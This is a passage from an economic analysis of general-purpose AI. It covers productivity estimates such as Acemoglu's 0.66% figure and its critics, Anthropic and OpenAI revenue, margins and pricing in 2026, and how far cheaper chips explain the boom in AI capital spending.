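The best-known estimate of what AI adds to a whole economy is in Daron Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), first circulated in 2024. The estimate uses Hulten's theorem, which implies that when AI makes some tasks cheaper, total factor productivity (how much the economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital) rises by roughly those tasks' share of the economy multiplied by the cost saving on them.

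He started with the tasks that AI could affect, about 20% of the economy. Firms would find it worthwhile to automate only about 23% of those within ten years, which leaves 4.6% of the economy. In experiments on writing and customer support, AI saved an average of 27% of labour costs. Labour makes up a little over half the cost of the work, so the total cost falls by about 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives 0.66%.

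That is the gain over ten years, or less than 0.07% a year. Acemoglu thought even this was too high, because the early experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn and check. When he allowed for harder tasks, his ten-year estimate fell to about 0.5%.

The result is the product of the inputs, so doubling any input doubles the result. The other rows below use invented inputs to show how much the result can change.

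| Tasks affected | Share worth automating | Labour saved on them | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23% | 27% | 0.66% (Acemoglu) |
| 20% | 23% | 50% | 1.2% |
| 20% | 100% | 27% | 2.9% |
| 40% | 50% | 50% | 5.4% |

The 23% figure is probably the most outdated. It came from a study of computer vision, where firms often had to pay for a system built for their own task. General-purpose models are already built, and the price of a given quality of answer has fallen several-fold a year. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) keeps Acemoglu's framework but uses newer studies and a wider range of affected occupations.

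The 27% saving has held up better than one might expect. If AI raises a developer's commits by 180%, each commit takes 64% less labour. But if it raises releases by 30%, each release takes only 23% less. Using 64% in Acemoglu's formula gives almost three times the gain of using 23%, but releases are closer to what customers receive.

*Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that the formula is presented as covering AI's effects on the whole economy but leaves out the most important ones, above all those on research and development. If AI made scientists more productive, new inventions could raise growth in industries that never use AI. The essay suggests that even a moderate shift towards research that relies heavily on computing could double productivity growth. That would far exceed a gain of 0.66%, but it is a conjecture about future research, while Acemoglu's inputs came from measurements of existing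 tools.

### Newer estimates and national statistics

More recent estimates are much higher. In *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026) projected gains in 65 American industries and concluded that AI could add up to 0.9 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth over the next decade, about fourteen times Acemoglu's figure. Their earlier OECD working paper, *Miracle or Myth?*, gave a range of 0.25 to 0.6 points.

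*AI Economics* (2026) compares Acemoglu's inputs with those behind an estimate that Anthropic published in January 2026. Anthropic, which sells the model in question, put the gain at 1.8 percentage points a year, or 0.7 to 1.2 after adjustments, including one for tasks the model fails at. In Markus' Academy's *The Impact of AI on US Productivity* (2026), the Stanford economist Nick Bloom contrasts the growth of 10% to 20% a year projected by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, with Acemoglu's 0.5% in total over a decade. Little is known about the likely gain, and Bloom suggests that managers' expectations may be the best data available.

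Official figures are also inconclusive. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports that output per hour in American businesses outside farming rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports average growth of 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% from 2007 to 2019. Productivity has therefore grown faster in this business cycle than in the last, but the cycle began three years before ChatGPT was released, and growth in the latest year was no faster than the cycle's average.

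Factors other than AI may explain the faster productivity growth. *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, an Economist article in The Nightly, points to tighter immigration policy, which removed many workers from farming and construction. Output per hour is relatively low in those sectors, so losing these workers raised the average without making anyone more productive. A fall in temporary employment had a similar effect.

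The article recommends looking at how many people use AI, how intensively they use it and how much it helps. It cites an estimate that 41% of American workers used generative AI at work in November 2025. If those workers used it for 5% of their hours and got 25% more done in those hours, national output per hour would see a one-time rise of about 0.5%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics revised its estimate of productivity growth for the second quarter of 2026 from 1.4% to 2.1%, so a gain of that size could easily go undetected.

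Some economists see an effect. Imas originally wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that AI's gains had not reached the aggregate statistics, but he changed his mind in March 2026 after a large upward revision. Highfill and Samuels compared American industries in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (2026) and found in their baseline model that AI raises productivity. They had to estimate the effect indirectly because the national accounts have no entry for AI.

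### Gains that arrive late

Defenders of AI's value attribute its small measured effects to the productivity J-curve, described in International Center for Law & Economics' *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (2026). When a technology such as electricity or computing arrives, firms have to redesign their work, train people and write new software before they get much out of it. This takes time and money but produces nothing that statisticians count, so measured productivity first falls or stagnates. It rises later, when the investment starts to raise output.

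Suppose a company with 100 employees assigns 10 of them to redesign its work around AI for two years. The other 90 each produce as much as before, so the company's measured output falls by 10%. The ten are building something valuable, but it isn't counted because no one sells it. In the third year they return to ordinary work, and the new methods raise everyone's output by 20%, so measured output rises by a third, from 90 to 120. Measured output therefore understates the company's progress in the first two years and overstates it in the third.

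At the company He and colleagues studied, developers' output rose by only about 12% when they started using AI, and it took roughly nine months of use to double. This is at least consistent with the idea that the gains depend on firms changing their methods. Software firms can do that quickly, so hospitals and banks may need much longer.

Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, told Fortune (2026) that American data for 2025 suggest a move from investment into a "harvest phase". He cautioned that confirming this would take several more periods of sustained growth. The 2.1% growth in the year to the third quarter of 2026 doesn't rule out his view, but it isn't enough to confirm it.

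This argument can be tested, although people could also use it to excuse any disappointing figure. If it is right, firms that redesigned their work in 2024 should pull ahead of similar firms that started later, and industries that use AI heavily should pull ahead of those that don't. If neither has happened by about 2030, the hidden investment was probably just a cost. The argument would also fail if firms stopped spending on redesign and their output per worker still didn't rise. National productivity alone is a poor test, because immigration or a recession could raise or lower it.

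### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI's economic effects to unfold over decades. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and getting people and organisations to change how they work. Methods can improve very quickly, but changing how people work takes longer because it depends on training, regulation, legal responsibility and habit. They point out that factories needed about forty years to benefit fully from electricity, because owners had to rebuild them around it.

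Much of the evidence fits this account. Even a company with unlimited AI tools and an explicit target needed ten months to double a fairly narrow measure of output, and it gained much less in its old code than in its new code. Small firms in McKinsey's survey scaled agents no more widely in 2026 than in 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor warned against judging AI by benchmarks, since passing a professional exam is very different from doing the job. The difference between lines of code and releases is a good example of their concern.

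But some things are changing faster than the comparison with electricity suggests. In Demirer and colleagues' data, which run only from 2022 to 2026, the effect on commits grew from 40% to 180%. The share of large organisations scaling agents rose from 27% to 40% in a single year. Firms can also get a new model over the internet without rebuilding their workplaces, though they may still have to reorganise the work around it.

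Narayanan and Kapoor give electricity and the internet as examples of normal technologies, although people often take "normal" to mean unimportant. If they are right, general-purpose AI will eventually add a great deal to output. Their view contradicts the claim that general AI has no productive use, but it gives investors a reason to expect a long wait.

It is harder to say whether AGI would also be slow to raise output. A factory had to move its machines to use electric motors, but it can hire a new engineer without changing much, because the engineer learns how the place works. A system that could do the same would avoid much of the reorganisation that slows today's models. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that ability is only part of the problem. Firms would still want to test such a system before trusting it with anything dangerous, regulators would want evidence, and somebody would have to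 answer for its mistakes. Even if a capable AI surgeon were available, a hospital might take years to let it operate alone.

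## Do consumers and firms pay for it?

Buyers already spend tens of billions of dollars a year on general-purpose models, even though economists struggle to measure what the models add to output. Spending is better evidence of demand than survey answers because it costs the buyer money. But it is evidence only of demand for today's models, since nobody sells AGI.

### Run rates and booked revenue

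AI companies often announce a run rate, which is a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a year. Booked revenue is what a company earned in a period that has ended. When sales grow quickly, the run rate can be much higher than booked revenue. Anthropic booked $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge*, but its run rate at the end of that year was about $9 billion.

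Anthropic's figures are more reliable, because the company filed accounts with the American securities regulator before selling shares to the public in November 2026. Its revenue was $41 million in 2023. In *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, Nolan (2026) reports revenue of $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $17 billion in the third. Quarterly growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third.

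Anthropic's run rate grew about as fast in October as in the third quarter. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) puts it at $81 billion on 31 October, up $10 billion in a month. That is a rise of 14%, which would compound to about 48% over a quarter. October's figures therefore show no sign that demand for Anthropic's products is close to saturation, which Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* raises as a possibility.

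However, a run rate can overstate annual revenue. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes a Reuters Breakingviews account, based on an unnamed source, of how Anthropic calculates its run rate. The company multiplies the last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13 and adds 12 times its monthly subscription income. If customers spend an extra $1 billion on one-off projects during those 28 days, the run rate rises by $13 billion, even though the projects bring in only $1 billion.

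OpenAI has not yet gone public, and most of its figures reach the press through people who have seen investor presentations. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, a Bloomberg story, relies on one such person for its third-quarter revenue figure, and OpenAI declined to comment. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*, which reported the figure first, also relies on an unnamed source. But Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*, attributes the figure to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, speaking at a conference.

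| Date | Company | Run rate | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | Anthropic | About $9 billion | Company announcement |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Over $30 billion | Company announcement |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | Over $47 billion | Company announcement |
| 30 September 2026 | Anthropic | $71 billion | Share-sale filing |
| 31 October 2026 | Anthropic | $81 billion | Share-sale filing |
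| August 2026 | OpenAI | Over $40 billion | Bloomberg report |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | About $50 billion | Press accounts of what OpenAI told investors |
| Late September 2026 | OpenAI | Nearly $70 billion | Axios, from unnamed sources |
| End of November 2026 | OpenAI | About $50 billion | EconoTimes |

Willison (2026) collected Anthropic's announcements, and Fortune (2026) cited Bloomberg's August figure for OpenAI. The September figure of $50 billion appears in a Russian report, *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). The last row comes from EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

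The $70 billion figure is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's quarterly revenue. It would mean sales of about $5.8 billion in September, which leaves $4.2 billion of the quarter's $10 billion for July and August, or $2.1 billion a month. OpenAI had averaged about $2.2 billion a month in the second quarter, so sales would have had to fall slightly in July and August and then almost triple in September. A run rate of $50 billion is much more believable, because it implies $4.2 billion in September and $2.9 billion in each of the other two months. Blake says different accounting explains part of the gap between the two figures.

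Anthropic and OpenAI also account for some sales differently, which makes their revenues harder to compare. If a customer buys $100 of AI through Amazon's cloud and Amazon keeps $20, Anthropic counts $100 as revenue and $20 as a selling cost. On some such sales, OpenAI counts only the remaining $80 as revenue. This matters because about 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through cloud companies.

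It probably doesn't explain Anthropic's whole lead, though. Anthropic spent about 19% of its revenue in that half on partner fees, marketing and sales staff combined. Even if all of that went to partner fees, removing the same share from third-quarter revenue would leave about $13.7 billion, still well above OpenAI's $10 billion.

### Few ChatGPT users pay

Most ChatGPT users don't pay for it. OpenAI told investors that ChatGPT had about 100 million paying customers, or 8.5% of its weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). Those figures imply nearly 1.2 billion weekly users, which matches the number OpenAI gave in September.

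Blake reports that business customers provided more than half of OpenAI's third-quarter revenue. Consumers and advertisers therefore provided less than $5 billion, or at most about $1.42 a month per weekly user. If all 100 million paying users were consumers, they paid less than $17 a month each. The average per paying consumer could be higher if the 100 million include employees whose firms pay for them.

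OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, and in August it said the ads were on course to bring in $1 billion a year. That is less than 10 cents a month for each user who doesn't pay. PYMNTS, citing the Wall Street Journal, says the results of the advertising business were unclear in November.

### Firms pay most of the money

The split is more lopsided at Anthropic. In the first nine months of 2026, customers who pay by usage brought in 79% of its revenue and subscribers 21%, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the private research firm Sacra. The subscriptions include both company and individual plans, so individual subscribers must have brought in less than 21%. If nearly all usage-based customers are firms or professional developers, businesses supplied at least two-thirds of the two companies' combined third-quarter revenue.

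A small number of these businesses spend heavily. About 11,900 customers each paid Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, up from about 950 a year earlier. Together they paid $26.1 billion, an average of $2.2 million each. About 250 of them paid more than $10 million, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. Sacra reports that the five largest supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months, roughly $1.7 billion each.

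Some large customers presumably build the models into their own products. When a coding company sells a programming tool built on Anthropic's model, the $1 billion it pays Anthropic is only as secure as the tool's sales. Adding the tool's sales to Anthropic's would also count some of the same spending twice.

Surveys of how many firms use AI are a poor substitute for these figures. The US Census Bureau regularly asks American businesses whether they use AI, but in November 2025 it broadened the question from use in producing goods or services to use in any business function. A bakery that uses a chatbot only to write job advertisements could have answered "no" before the change and "yes" after it, so a jump at that date is weak evidence that adoption rose. The survey also counts a firm that spends millions on AI the same as one where a single employee has a free account.

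### Is it mostly programming?

Anthropic's filing divides revenue into usage charges and subscriptions, not by use, such as coding or customer service. The figures reported for OpenAI don't separate revenue by use either, so nobody outside the companies can say exactly how much customers pay for search or companionship.

But the filing does contain a strong hint about programming. Employees who used Claude through a company account, but not for coding, cost their employers less than $75 a month on average, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). The heaviest 5% of those using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, cost about 20 times as much, according to *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

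A few programmers can account for most of a firm's AI bill. A firm might have 10 programmers and 90 other employees, all using Claude. If each programmer's use costs $856 a month, the figure from the company that He and colleagues studied, and each other employee's use costs $75, the programmers account for 56% of the spending.

So today's revenue is weak evidence that buyers want generality, and some of it could go to specialised coding products. Cursor, which makes programming tools, already has its own coding model, Composer 2.5. According to Sacra, though, Cursor built it on a general model, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, just as the medical models started from general ones.

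Some evidence suggests wider use. More than half of Anthropic's large customers now use both its developer platform and at least one of its applications, up from about 30% at the end of 2025. But Claude Code is one of those applications, so some of these customers may have bought a second way to write software. Sacra's examples outside programming include an insurance underwriting process that the accounting firm PwC cut from 10 weeks to 10 days. OpenAI now sells a version of ChatGPT for investment banking and a cheaper model for work such as processing invoices, but launching these products doesn't show that customers are buying them.

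Firms spend far less on AI for either kind of user than on a salary. At the $50 an hour used in the break-even example, a full-time employee costs about $8,000 a month. The $75 spent on a non-coding user is less than 1% of that, and the $1,500 or so spent on each of the heaviest coders is about 19%. Firms find today's models easy to justify because $75 buys only an hour and a half of an employee's time, but we can learn little from these sums about what firms would pay for AGI.

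### What free users would pay

A user who pays nothing may still value the service highly. Willingness to pay is the most a person would give for a product, and consumer surplus is the difference between that and the price. Someone who would pay up to $50 a month for ChatGPT but pays $20 has a surplus of $30. Someone who would pay only $12 uses the free version instead, which gives them a surplus of $12 but adds nothing to OpenAI's subscription revenue.

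Economists can estimate this value by asking users how much money they would accept to give the service up for a month. The answers are more trustworthy if some participants actually lose access and receive the money. This method usually gives higher values than asking users what they would pay for the service, because people tend to demand more for giving up something they already have.

The amount people ask for also depends on which service they have to give up. A user might accept $3 to lose ChatGPT, because Google's Gemini has a free version too, but demand $40 to lose every chatbot. The $40 is the better measure of demand for general-purpose models, while the $3 is more relevant to how much OpenAI can charge.

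The surplus could be very large. If the roughly 1.08 billion people who use ChatGPT without paying each valued it at a hypothetical $5 a month, their surplus would be about $65 billion a year, more than OpenAI's run rate. A large surplus would be good evidence against the claim that general AI has no use. But it wouldn't fund any research, because OpenAI doesn't receive it as revenue.

### Does revenue cover the cost of serving customers?

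A company can sell a lot by charging less than its product costs to provide. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, shows whether it is doing this. For an AI company, that cost is mainly inference.

Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.4 billion serving customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. That leaves about 85% of revenue, compared with 12% a year earlier. Partner fees, marketing and other selling costs reduce that share to 66%. Anthropic counts free users' computing as a marketing expense, and Tom's Hardware estimates it at no more than $640 million. Subtracting that as well leaves 62%.

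Anthropic has some freedom in drawing up these figures, because it runs training, research and customers' requests on the same machines and doesn't disclose how it divides the bill. If it counted some customers' requests as research, the margin would look too high. But even if its entire $8.9 billion computing bill had gone on serving customers, 45% of revenue would have been left. The same calculation leaves 42% for the third quarter, when Anthropic had to buy expensive computing at short notice. So its customers seem to pay more than it costs to serve them, though not always enough to cover research and salaries too.

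OpenAI's position is less clear. Its adjusted operating margin was −109% in the third quarter, so it spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue. That spending includes research and training, so we can't tell from it whether OpenAI loses money on serving customers. OpenAI also supports far more free users, about eleven for each paying user. A paying user who brings in $10 a month more than they cost to serve can cover those free users only if each costs less than about 93 cents a month.

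### A subscriber who costs more than the fee

Flat fees are also a problem because the heaviest users cost far more to serve than the average user. Suppose a programmer pays $100 a month for one of Anthropic's Max plans, and on each of 22 working days Claude Opus 5.5 reads 10 million tokens for him and writes half a million. Anthropic charges usage-based customers $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written, so one of them would pay $50 a day for the same work, or $1,100 a month, before discounts.

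If serving costs about 15% of the list price, in line with the margin above, serving the programmer costs Anthropic $165, and it loses $65 on him. The table compares him with two lighter users of the same plan.

| Subscriber | Usage at list price | Approximate cost to serve | Left from the $100 fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | $100 | $15 | $85 |
| Moderate | $400 | $60 | $40 |
| Heavy | $1,100 | $165 | −$65 |

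The plan can still make money. If 60 of every 100 subscribers are light users, 30 moderate and 10 heavy, the 100 together pay $10,000 and cost $4,350 to serve. Like a gym membership, the plan relies on light users to cover the cost of heavy ones, and it loses money if too many light users become heavy. That is a real risk once people give long jobs to agents instead of typing questions.

The calculation changes when computing is scarce, and Anthropic says that customers want more than its machines can supply. If it could have sold the heavy user's computing to someone else at list price, serving him costs the company $1,100 in lost sales and leaves it $1,000 worse off. This opportunity cost, which also appears in Restrepo's model, gives the company a good reason to limit subscribers' usage even while the plan as a whole is profitable.

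### Competition from cheaper models

An 85% margin also gives competitors room to undercut. A company that hosts an open-weight model has no training costs to recover. If it served an equally good model as cheaply as Anthropic does, it could charge 20 cents for what Anthropic sells for a dollar and still cover the 15 cents of serving costs. The best open models are only a few months behind the best closed ones, so companies can charge high prices for closed models mainly to customers who will pay extra for that lead.

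Many customers evidently will pay, but prices are falling. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, roughly 3% of what it would otherwise have earned. Anthropic says that Opus 5.5, released in September, cut customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with its predecessor. Customers would have to run about 67% more tasks for revenue to stay the same. Tom's Hardware quotes the company as saying that it made the cuts "while preserving our margins", which is possible because the new model is more efficient.

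Companies can also switch developers fairly easily. Sacra says companies often use both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them as new models come out. The legal software company Spellbook moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing product for lawyers. Such a move hurts one developer, but total spending on general-purpose models may not change.

### Will they keep paying?

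So far, Anthropic's business customers as a group have kept paying for general AI, contrary to the prediction that firms would try it and then stop. The company's net revenue retention is about 900%, which means that customers from a year ago now spend, in total, about nine times what they spent then. The measure leaves out individual subscribers, and it doesn't show whether firms have found good uses for AI or their managers have told everybody to use more of it.

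The record is also very short. About 87% of the revenue Anthropic has booked since the start of 2023 came in the first nine months of 2026, so customers have not yet put most of this spending through an annual budget review. At the end of September, customers had signed contracts for $13.8 billion of future sales, only about ten weeks' worth at that month's run rate. Customers can leave much faster than Anthropic can end its computing contracts.

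Growth can also stall without customers leaving. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's run rate did not rise in October or November and that its quarterly performance was almost 20% below its own projections.

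## Did cheap hardware draw the investment in, and what could end it?

The fourth link of the argument is that money and people move into research because general AI has become affordable and buyers want it. Money has moved into general-purpose models, but cheap hardware may not have attracted it, because frontier models became far more expensive to train over the same years. Customers pay Anthropic and OpenAI tens of billions of dollars a year, but technology companies spend several times as much on chips and data centres.

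### From video games to data centres

Cheap hardware mattered most at the beginning. By the end of the 1980s, researchers already had most of the ideas behind neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting the strengths of many connections. Training one takes an enormous number of simple multiplications, which ordinary processors did largely one after another, while graphics chips could do many at once. These chips had been developed for video games, so gamers had paid for the work.

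In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto spent about six days training a network on two gaming cards that cost roughly $500 each. Their network won the ImageNet contest for recognising objects in photographs, with an error rate of 15.3% against 26.2% for the runner-up. That year, a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with four graphics chips and two ordinary cores.

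The computer scientist Sara Hooker calls this a "hardware lottery". An idea wins it by suiting the hardware and software that happen to exist, even if other ideas are just as good. Companies had tried to build special chips for neural networks in the 1980s and 1990s but had too few customers to survive. The hardware eventually came from commercial demand for games rather than AI.

Hooker's idea also raises a problem for the old argument, because chip makers now design for the calculations that today's networks use most. One alternative design for image recognition, the capsule network, runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on AI chips. If AGI needs a different kind of program, cheap AI chips will help less in developing that program, and may even discourage people from looking for it.

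After 2012, researchers found that bigger networks usually worked better. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues showed that a language model's prediction errors fall smoothly as developers increase its size, data and compute. Investors could then estimate how much a larger training run would reduce those errors, but not how much customers would pay for the result. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, gave them the first evidence of mass demand.

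Most of the money has gone into capital expenditure. The four largest American buyers are Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. The January, July and October plans in the table come from Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), and his figures also imply the 2024 total. The Financial Times compiled the other two figures.

| Period | Capital expenditure of the four companies |
|---|---|
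| 2024 | About $250 billion |
| 2025 | About $410 billion |
| 2026, as planned in January | At least $640 billion |
| 2026, as planned after first-quarter results | About $725 billion |
| 2026, as planned in July | $720 billion to $745 billion |
| 2026, as planned in October | $720 billion to $740 billion |

Not all of this spending is for AI. Amazon's cloud business accounted for only about two-thirds of the company's capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026. The small reduction in October came from Microsoft, which cut its spending plan by $5 billion because suppliers delivered capacity late, so it doesn't show weaker demand.

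### How much of the growth came from cheaper chips?

The compute used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's estimates, while computing power per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year. Because these rates multiply, dividing the growth between causes requires logarithms, which add. The natural logarithm of 1.49 is 0.399 and that of 5 is 1.609, so cheaper chips account for about a quarter of the growth.

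Cottier and colleagues' estimate that training costs grew 2.4-fold a year makes it possible to divide up the rest.

| Source of growth | Yearly factor | Logarithm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper chips | 1.49 | 0.399 | 25% |
| More money spent on each run | 2.4 | 0.875 | 54% |
| Unexplained | 1.4 | 0.335 | 21% |
| Total | 5 | 1.609 | 100% |

The unexplained part may come partly from comparing different periods, since the chip figure covers 2023 to 2025, the cost figure starts in 2016, and the compute trend starts even earlier. Developers have also switched to lower-precision numbers, which speeds up training, but Epoch AI's price measure excludes that gain by design. They may also be leaving their chips idle less often.

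Longer training runs also add compute. A developer that trains for 180 days instead of 90 uses twice as much compute without buying another chip, but Cottier and colleagues' method counts longer runs as extra spending. The chip trend is also uncertain, ranging from 36% to 66% a year, and that alone puts the share attributed to cheaper chips anywhere between 19% and 31%.

Older figures support a similar conclusion. *On AI and Compute*, an essay from March 2019, discusses OpenAI's finding that the compute used in the largest AI projects had doubled every 3.5 months since 2012. Ryan Carey, then a researcher in Oxford, had pointed out that compute per dollar was growing 4 to 12 times more slowly. By that estimate, cheaper chips accounted for between 8% and 25% of the growth rate.

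Carey concluded that even companies as large as Google and Amazon could not keep up this pace for more than about two and a half years. The pace did slow, from more than tenfold a year to about fivefold, but their budgets grew far more than one might have expected in 2019. The essay treated Google's research budget of just over $20 billion as a natural limit, and Alphabet's capital expenditure for 2026 is about ten times that.

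Cheaper hardware may account for more of the growth in compute than its direct share suggests, because lower prices can also encourage developers to spend more. If the run that trained GPT-4 had cost ten times as much, OpenAI might never have paid for it. The size of this effect depends on how strongly the amount of compute people buy responds to its price. For cheaper chips to explain all of the fivefold growth, developers would have to use about 4% more compute for each 1% rise in computing power per dollar.

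Even such a strong response doesn't fit the timing of the investment boom. The boom was already under way between early 2023 and mid-2024, when computing power per dollar grew at only about 6% a year. At that rate, a fourfold response would have raised compute by about 27% a year, far below the trend. In 2026, the four companies raised their spending plans even though chip rents and memory prices were rising, though part of the increase went to covering those higher prices.

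Investment may also have made chips cheaper. A reader of *On AI and Compute* predicted that huge demand for AI processors would lead manufacturers to build more factories and learn to make the chips at lower cost. Nvidia designed Blackwell with AI customers in mind, so the boom probably caused some of the fall in the price of computing after mid-2024.

### Four explanations

Besides cheaper hardware, the money may have come because investors saw what models could do, because companies feared their rivals, or because some investors were betting on AGI itself. Spending would rise and fall at different times under each explanation.

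| Explanation | When spending should rise | When spending should fall |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | When computing gets cheaper | When computing gets more expensive |
| Demonstrated capability | After a model does something new | After a disappointing model |
| Rivalry | After a competitor spends more | When competitors hold back or run out of money |
| Bets on AGI | Before there is much revenue | When people stop believing that AGI is near |

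Demonstrated capability best fits the main turning points in investment. Companies began hiring neural-network researchers in large numbers after the 2012 result, and spending took off after ChatGPT. Disappointment also has some effect. According to NDTV Profit's *Is AI Boom Hitting A Wall?*, the Wall Street Journal attributed much of OpenAI's stalled revenue to the weak reception of its latest model, GPT-6.2. Nvidia's shares fell about 8% on the day of the report, but nobody had yet announced a cut in spending.

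Rivalry can make companies spend more than any of them would like. Suppose two companies are each deciding whether to spend $100 billion on data centres:

- If neither builds, each earns $50 billion from its existing services.
- If only one builds, it earns $200 billion, or $100 billion after the cost, and the other loses its customers and earns nothing.
- If both build, each earns $120 billion, or $20 billion after the cost.

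Each company does better by building, whatever the other does, but they both end up with $20 billion instead of $50 billion.

Investors seem to see the industry roughly this way. The Business Times' *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026) reports that they worry about both overspending and falling behind by spending too little. But companies compete only if there is something worth winning, so rivalry can't have started the boom without one of the other causes.

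Bets on AGI explain some of the early money. OpenAI's founders were aiming for AGI from 2015, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in the company in 2019, when it had hardly any revenue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's share-sale filing as a plan to have AI improve AI and a claim that the company will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds. On that reading, the bet on more advanced AI is hard to separate from the fear of rivals.

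The owners of the data centres give their shareholders a more ordinary reason for investing. Fitzgerald counted no mentions of superintelligence when Amazon and Google presented their results. Amazon instead told investors that its cloud revenue could grow by more than 40% in each of the next two years. But some of that revenue comes from companies such as Anthropic, so Amazon's shareholders are partly exposed to a bet on AGI.

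A few years earlier, hardly any commercial investor would have made such a bet. Futurism's *If We Ever Want Artificial General Intelligence, Governments Need To Invest* reports on a panel of technology investors at a 2018 conference in Prague. The investors wanted their money back within five to ten years and thought AGI was much too far away for that, so they said governments would have to pay.

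ChatGPT came out four years later, and Anthropic made its first operating profit in 2026, within ten years of the panel. The investors may still have been right about AGI, since nobody has sold one. They missed that an unfinished step towards it might sell, as Bostrom had argued in 1998. One panellist, Marian Gazdik, did say that investors behave like sheep and wait for somebody else to make the first big move, which is a fair description of what happened after ChatGPT.

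The timing suggests that cheap graphics chips made the first demonstrations possible, the demonstrations attracted investment, and competition then increased it. Bets on AGI kept a few laboratories going before they had customers. So the old argument is right that hardware had to become cheap enough for somebody to try, but falling prices don't explain the size of the investment boom.

### Do bigger markets attract research?

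Economists have tested a more general version of the fourth link on other industries. In *Invention and Economic Growth* (1966), Jacob Schmookler compared American patents with investment in industries such as railways. When railways bought more equipment, inventors patented more railway improvements, usually after purchases had risen. He concluded that demand largely steers invention. But a promising invention can also lead people to buy more equipment, and his data couldn't fully rule out that explanation.

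Acemoglu and Joshua Linn avoided this problem in *Market Size in Innovation* (2004). As the baby boomers aged, the markets for some drugs grew and others shrank. Drug research did not cause this demographic change, so a link between market size and new drugs is good evidence that the market affects research. They estimated that a 1% larger market brings roughly 4% to 6% more new drugs, depending on which drugs one counts.

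Later estimates are much smaller. Pierre Dubois and colleagues, in *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (2015), used newer data from several countries and found that a 1% larger market leads to about 0.23% more new drugs. At that rate, doubling a market would produce about 17% more new drugs. If Acemoglu and Linn's lower estimate held for so large a change, doubling the market would produce 16 times as many, which is implausible.

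Both studies support the claim that buyers attract research, but the smaller estimate suggests that research grows much less than sales. The studies also count finished drugs rather than money spent. Heart patients exist whether or not anyone invents a new heart drug, whereas the market for general-purpose models barely existed before the models did. Better models attract customers, whose payments fund further improvements, and AI has no independent source of demand, like an ageing population, to show which came first.

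### Can the spending pay for itself?

Anthropic and OpenAI took in about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, while the four large buyers spent over $210 billion on capital expenditure. This comparison makes the spending look worse than it is, because a data centre serves customers for years and the buyers have other revenue.

A better comparison spreads the cost over the life of the assets. Alphabet says that about 65% of its technical spending goes on servers and networks, which it expects to last six years, and the rest on data centres that last 7 to 40 years. If all four companies split this year's $730 billion the same way and the buildings lasted 20 years, the spending would cost them about $92 billion a year. The cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft took in about $39 billion more in the third quarter than a year earlier, or $157 billion over a full year.

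So the spending could pay for itself, but the margin isn't safe. The extra revenue also has to cover electricity, staff and interest, and some of it comes from AI companies that are spending their own investors' money. If the servers stay useful for only three years, the yearly cost rises to $171 billion, more than all the extra revenue. The rise in H100 rents in 2026 shows that old chips can keep their value, at least during a shortage.

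### Why the buyers now need other people's money

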